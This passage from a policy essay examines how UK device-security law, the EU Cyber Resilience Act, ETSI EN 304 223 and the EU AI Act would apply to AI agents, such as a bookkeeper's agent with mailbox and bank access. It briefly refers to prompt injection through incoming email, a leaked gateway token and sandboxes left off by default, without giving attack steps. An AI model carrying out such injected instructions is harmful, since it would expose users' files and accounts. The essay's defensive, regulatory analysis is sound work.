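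The three rules correspond to the first three guidelines of the 2018 code, which were listed first because they were expected to bring the largest benefits in the short term. They are also cheap to follow and easy to enforce, since an inspector can check them using the device's login page and the manufacturer's website. The fourth guideline, on storing credentials securely, would have required the inspector to open the device and judge how well it protects a key.

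Under the Act, manufacturers declare their own compliance and may not sell a product in the UK without a statement of compliance or a summary of one. The statement can be digital, according to the UK Government's guidance page *Regulations*. The UK Government's *Explanatory Note* says a manufacturer also counts as compliant if it meets certain conditions, which refer to the matching parts of EN 303 645. Following this voluntary standard has therefore become an accepted way to comply with the law.

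Importers and distributors have duties too, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and a continuing breach can cost another £20,000 a day.

There is little evidence on whether the law works. *Cyber security of consumer IoT*, a study for the British technology department (DSIT), looked at manufacturers' compliance and awareness before the rules took effect, so it provides a baseline but cannot show whether attacks have fallen since. Any fall would be hard to attribute to the law, because manufacturers sell the same models in many countries and people keep old devices for years. Australia has nonetheless adopted rules that closely follow the British ones, according to the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2025).

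The British law does not protect the bookkeeper, because it covers physical devices, exempts most laptops and does not apply to an agent installed later.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that businesses supply in the EU and that can exchange data with a device or network. Its requirements describe objectives and mostly do not specify the technology. Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025) reproduces the central requirement, that products must "ensure an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks".

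A manufacturer first assesses the risks of its product, including those of uses it can reasonably foresee. It then applies the more detailed requirements that are relevant. Among other things, the product must:

- have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale
- come with secure default settings
- protect the confidentiality of stored data, for example by encrypting it
- offer few points of attack and limit the damage from an incident
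- record security-relevant activity, unless the user opts out

The manufacturer must also test the product regularly and fix vulnerabilities without delay. Security updates are normally free and, where technically feasible, separate from new features. Support must last at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

The risk assessment gives manufacturers limited freedom. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises guidance that the European Commission adopted in July. Manufacturers cannot use their own costs or appetite for risk to decide what is secure enough. If they cannot address a risk with the available measures, they may have to change what the product does. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security firm SCHUTZWERK, gives the example of a product with an unprotected control interface. Telling customers to use the product only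 on trusted networks does not replace a login.

The same reasoning should apply to an agent that a vendor advertises for sorting email. The vendor could hardly meet its duty by warning users about emails from strangers, because mailboxes regularly receive them. It would have to limit what the agent can do after reading such an email.

The rule on default settings may help ordinary users most. In the versions described earlier, Claude Code and OpenClaw both leave their sandboxes off until the user turns them on. The Act does not name sandboxes, but a vendor would have to justify that default in its risk assessment. The argument that a sandbox breaks programming tools might work for a product aimed at programmers, but it would be much weaker for one aimed at bookkeepers.

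The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is poorly suited to agents. Prompt injection is a known and unsolved weakness, so a strict reading would bar vendors from selling any agent that reads outside text. A more workable reading would treat injection as a risk vendors must contain and apply the ban to specific flaws, such as the one that caused OpenClaw to leak its gateway token. Regulators or courts may eventually have to choose between these readings.

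### Who checks the product

Most manufacturers can assess their own products. They write a technical file, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. National authorities can ask for the file later. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach 15 million euros or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Two groups of listed products face stricter assessment. The first includes browsers, password managers, operating systems and general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes. Their manufacturers may assess themselves only if they follow an officially recognised standard or certification scheme that covers the requirements. Otherwise, an approved outside assessor must review the design, test samples and later audit how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities. The second group, which includes firewalls, container runtimes and hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines),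 generally needs an outside assessment even if the manufacturer follows such a standard or scheme.

In September, Fermigier (2026) noted in *Cyber Resilience Act*, a review for a French open-source website, that the EU had not yet published a reference to any harmonised standard for the Act. Until it does, makers of browsers and password managers cannot use such a standard to avoid an outside assessment.

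Whether a product belongs on the list depends on its core functionality. An AI browser is still a browser, but an agent that opens web pages as one of many tools probably is not. An assistant that stores passwords for its own use is probably not a password manager, though a credential broker might be. Orrick notes that modules sold separately count as separate products, so a vendor that sells its broker as an add-on might need to have the broker assessed separately.

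The strictest checks may therefore apply to the container an agent runs in, while the vendor assesses the agent itself. Checking containers strictly makes some sense, because a flaw in a popular container runtime affects everything that runs in it, but even a secure container does not protect a mailbox that the agent can access. If legislators classified products by how much damage a compromise could cause, there would be a good case for listing agents with access to a bank account and a mailbox. The entry for smart-home assistants may already cover some agents that also control lights and locks.

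For matters the Act covers, a member state cannot impose further security requirements on products for sale. A ministry or company can still demand more when it buys, so a hospital could insist on an agent with a sandbox even if other buyers do not.

### Installed, hosted and open-source agents

How the bookkeeper gets the agent largely determines whether the Act applies.

| The bookkeeper's agent | Does the Act apply? | Status of the AI model or hosted service |
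|---|---|---|
| Paid program on the laptop, with the vendor's own model | Yes | Probably part of the product |
| Paid program on the laptop, with another company's model | Yes | A component whose risks the vendor must assess |
| Phone app or browser extension for an agent that the same vendor hosts | Yes | Probably part of the product |
| Website that works only through an ordinary browser | Generally no | Outside the Act |
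| Free open-source program that nobody makes money from | No, but an organisation behind it may have lighter duties | Depends on who supplies it |

Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says the July guidance includes apps and browser extensions that run on the user's device, but generally excludes web applications accessed only through a browser.

A remote service counts as part of a product if it processes data at a distance, the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer designed the software or had it made to order. The model behind Claude Cowork seems to meet all three conditions, because Anthropic makes both the desktop program and the model. If a small vendor's agent uses a model from OpenAI, the third condition is not met, and the vendor must treat the model like any bought-in component, by checking the supplier and building safeguards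 into its own product.

The European Commission's March 2026 draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)*, applies the test to a banking app. The product includes the bank's interface that receives payment requests from the app, but not the ledger behind it, although the bank must still consider what would happen if somebody tampered with the ledger. A customer support chat from an outside company is a component, and the draft suggests isolating it from the core banking functions. An agent vendor could similarly let an outside model propose a payment but give it no direct access to the bank.

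These rules can apply differently to nearly identical agents. If the bookkeeper uses a hosted agent only through a website, the Act does not require the vendor to secure it. If the vendor adds a phone app that depends on the same service, the Act probably covers that service too. Large and medium-sized cloud providers have security duties under another EU law, NIS 2, but those duties concern the provider's own risk management, not the design of a particular agent.

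Whether the Act covers open-source software also depends on whether anyone supplies it commercially. Charging for the program counts as commercial supply, as does using it to make money from other products or services, or demanding personal data for most purposes other than security. Codex's command-line program is open source, but it would probably count as commercial because OpenAI earns money from the models it uses.

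OpenClaw would be outside the main rules if its maintainers made no money from it. An organisation that supports such a project over time may still be an "open-source software steward". Stewards need a security policy and must cooperate with authorities, but they need not meet the product requirements and cannot attach the CE mark. A company that sold a version of OpenClaw to bookkeepers would have all the duties of a manufacturer, including checking the open-source parts with due care, but those duties would not protect a bookkeeper who downloaded the same code for free.

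### Reporting now, product rules from December 2027

In July, the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* confirmed that the Act's reporting duties would still start on 11 September 2026 and its main duties on 11 December 2027.

Manufacturers must now report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) sets out the deadlines. If the vendor of a paid assistant establishes that thieves are using a flaw to steal its customers' tokens, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report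 is due within a month.

The reporting duty covers products already on the market and continues after support ends. According to SCHUTZWERK, the reporting period starts only once the manufacturer is reasonably certain that somebody has exploited the flaw in its own product, so a published attack technique is not enough. It is again unclear whether a successful prompt injection counts. A large vendor might have to report continually if it does, but the theft of the tax file could go unreported under the Act if it does not.

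The Act would not have sped up OpenAI's slow notification of the Medicare breach, because it covers only products on the market and the agent involved was an internal research agent.

Products placed on the market before December 2027 do not have to meet the other requirements unless they are substantially modified after that. Under the Commission's draft, every copy of a software version counts as placed on the market when the manufacturer first offers that version. A vendor could therefore release an agent in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged without meeting those requirements.

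Few agents stay unchanged for long, but only a substantial modification ends the exemption. An update counts as one if it changes the product's intended purpose or adds security risks that the original assessment did not foresee. Letting an agent that sorts invoices also make payments would almost certainly qualify. Replacing its model with a newer one is harder to classify, because the agent's functions stay the same while its resistance to prompt injection may rise or fall.

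### EN 304 223, the European baseline for AI systems

ETSI has also written a security standard for AI. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces it to a British government code of practice and to guidelines from the British and US cyber agencies. AI security has thus moved from a voluntary code to a European standard, the same first two steps that smart devices took. National standards bodies had to adopt the standard by 30 September 2026, but their adoption does not oblige companies to follow it.

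The ETSI standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has 13 principles that run from design to disposal. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Several of the requirements would help with agents. An AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and the risk of those permissions must be assessed. Operators must log what the system and its users do, and developers must test the system's security before release. A companion document explains how to assess conformity.

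These provisions do not include any of the four controls. The standard requires separate environments for developing and tuning models, but not a sandbox for a running agent. It requires protection of sensitive data without specifying encryption, and it has no rule on outgoing connections. It recommends that developers make human oversight possible, but does not list actions that need approval.

Its best provision on oversight requires a developer or operator that relies on people to reduce a risk to build technical measures for that oversight and verify them. A vendor that relied on approval prompts might therefore have to show that people notice dangerous requests.

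The standard is less strict than the Cyber Resilience Act about acceptable risk because it lets operators consider the cost of a control and their own risk tolerance. Under the standard, organisations should also train staff and maintain an incident plan, even though a self-employed bookkeeper who connects an agent to client files might count as an operator.

### Where the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act's security and oversight requirements apply mainly to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on what people use it for. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that files invoices would not, even with full access to a bank account. High-risk systems must resist attempts to manipulate them. The people overseeing them must be able to override or stop them, and must be aware of the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which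 is closely related to approval fatigue.

The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and protect the models. These duties guard against theft of a model more directly than theft of a client's file. If a high-risk system is also covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, meeting that law's requirements can also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. The Commission may publish further guidance on how the two laws fit together.

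| Control | Cyber Resilience Act | EN 304 223 | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed execution | Not named, but products must limit the damage from incidents | Only for development and tuning | Not named |
| Encryption of stored data | Named as one way to protect confidentiality | Not named, but sensitive data needs protection | Not named |
| Network isolation | Not named, but products must limit points of attack | Not named, but permissions on other systems must be minimal | Not named |
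| Human approval | Not required | Oversight recommended, with no list of actions | Oversight required, but not approval of every action |

### Costs, objections and what changed

When the European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, it estimated compliance costs of up to 29 billion euros, or roughly 2% of the market's turnover of about 1,485 billion. It expected companies to save 180 to 290 billion euros a year from fewer and less damaging incidents. The savings are much less certain than the costs because they depend on how many attacks the rules prevent. The 2% is also an average, and the share varies widely between companies. A company with five employees has to write a technical file just as a large one does, but has far fewer sales to spread the cost over.

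Lawmakers allowed small firms to use a simplified form for the technical file and exempted the smallest from fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. The Commission's guidance includes 67 examples intended particularly for small firms. These measures reduce the paperwork but not the work of securing the product, which seems right because a stolen tax file does the same harm whatever the vendor's size.

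Open-source developers feared in 2022 that the law would make volunteers liable for code that companies use for free. Fermigier thinks the final text and the July guidance spare individual contributors and projects that make no money. Stewards face no fines, and makers of listed open-source products can assess those products themselves if they publish their technical files. The Act's preamble mentions donations above a project's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity, but according to Orrick, under the guidance a donation link alone does not show an intention to profit, even if the donations exceed the costs.

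Larger companies complained about the treatment of cloud services. The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE said in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing solutions under the CRA* (2025) that manufacturers still did not know how far the Act covered these services. The three conditions address much of that complaint, but the guidance is not binding and each manufacturer has to apply the conditions to its own product.

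CircleID's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act Regime*, an opinion piece, calls the Act's mandates unworkable and proposes replacing it with a simpler law based on existing standards. The criticism has some force because, without harmonised standards, a small vendor cannot easily tell what "appropriate" security means for an agent. A harmonised standard for agents could settle that without a new law, for example by requiring that the sandbox be on by default and that the agent be unable to change its own permissions.
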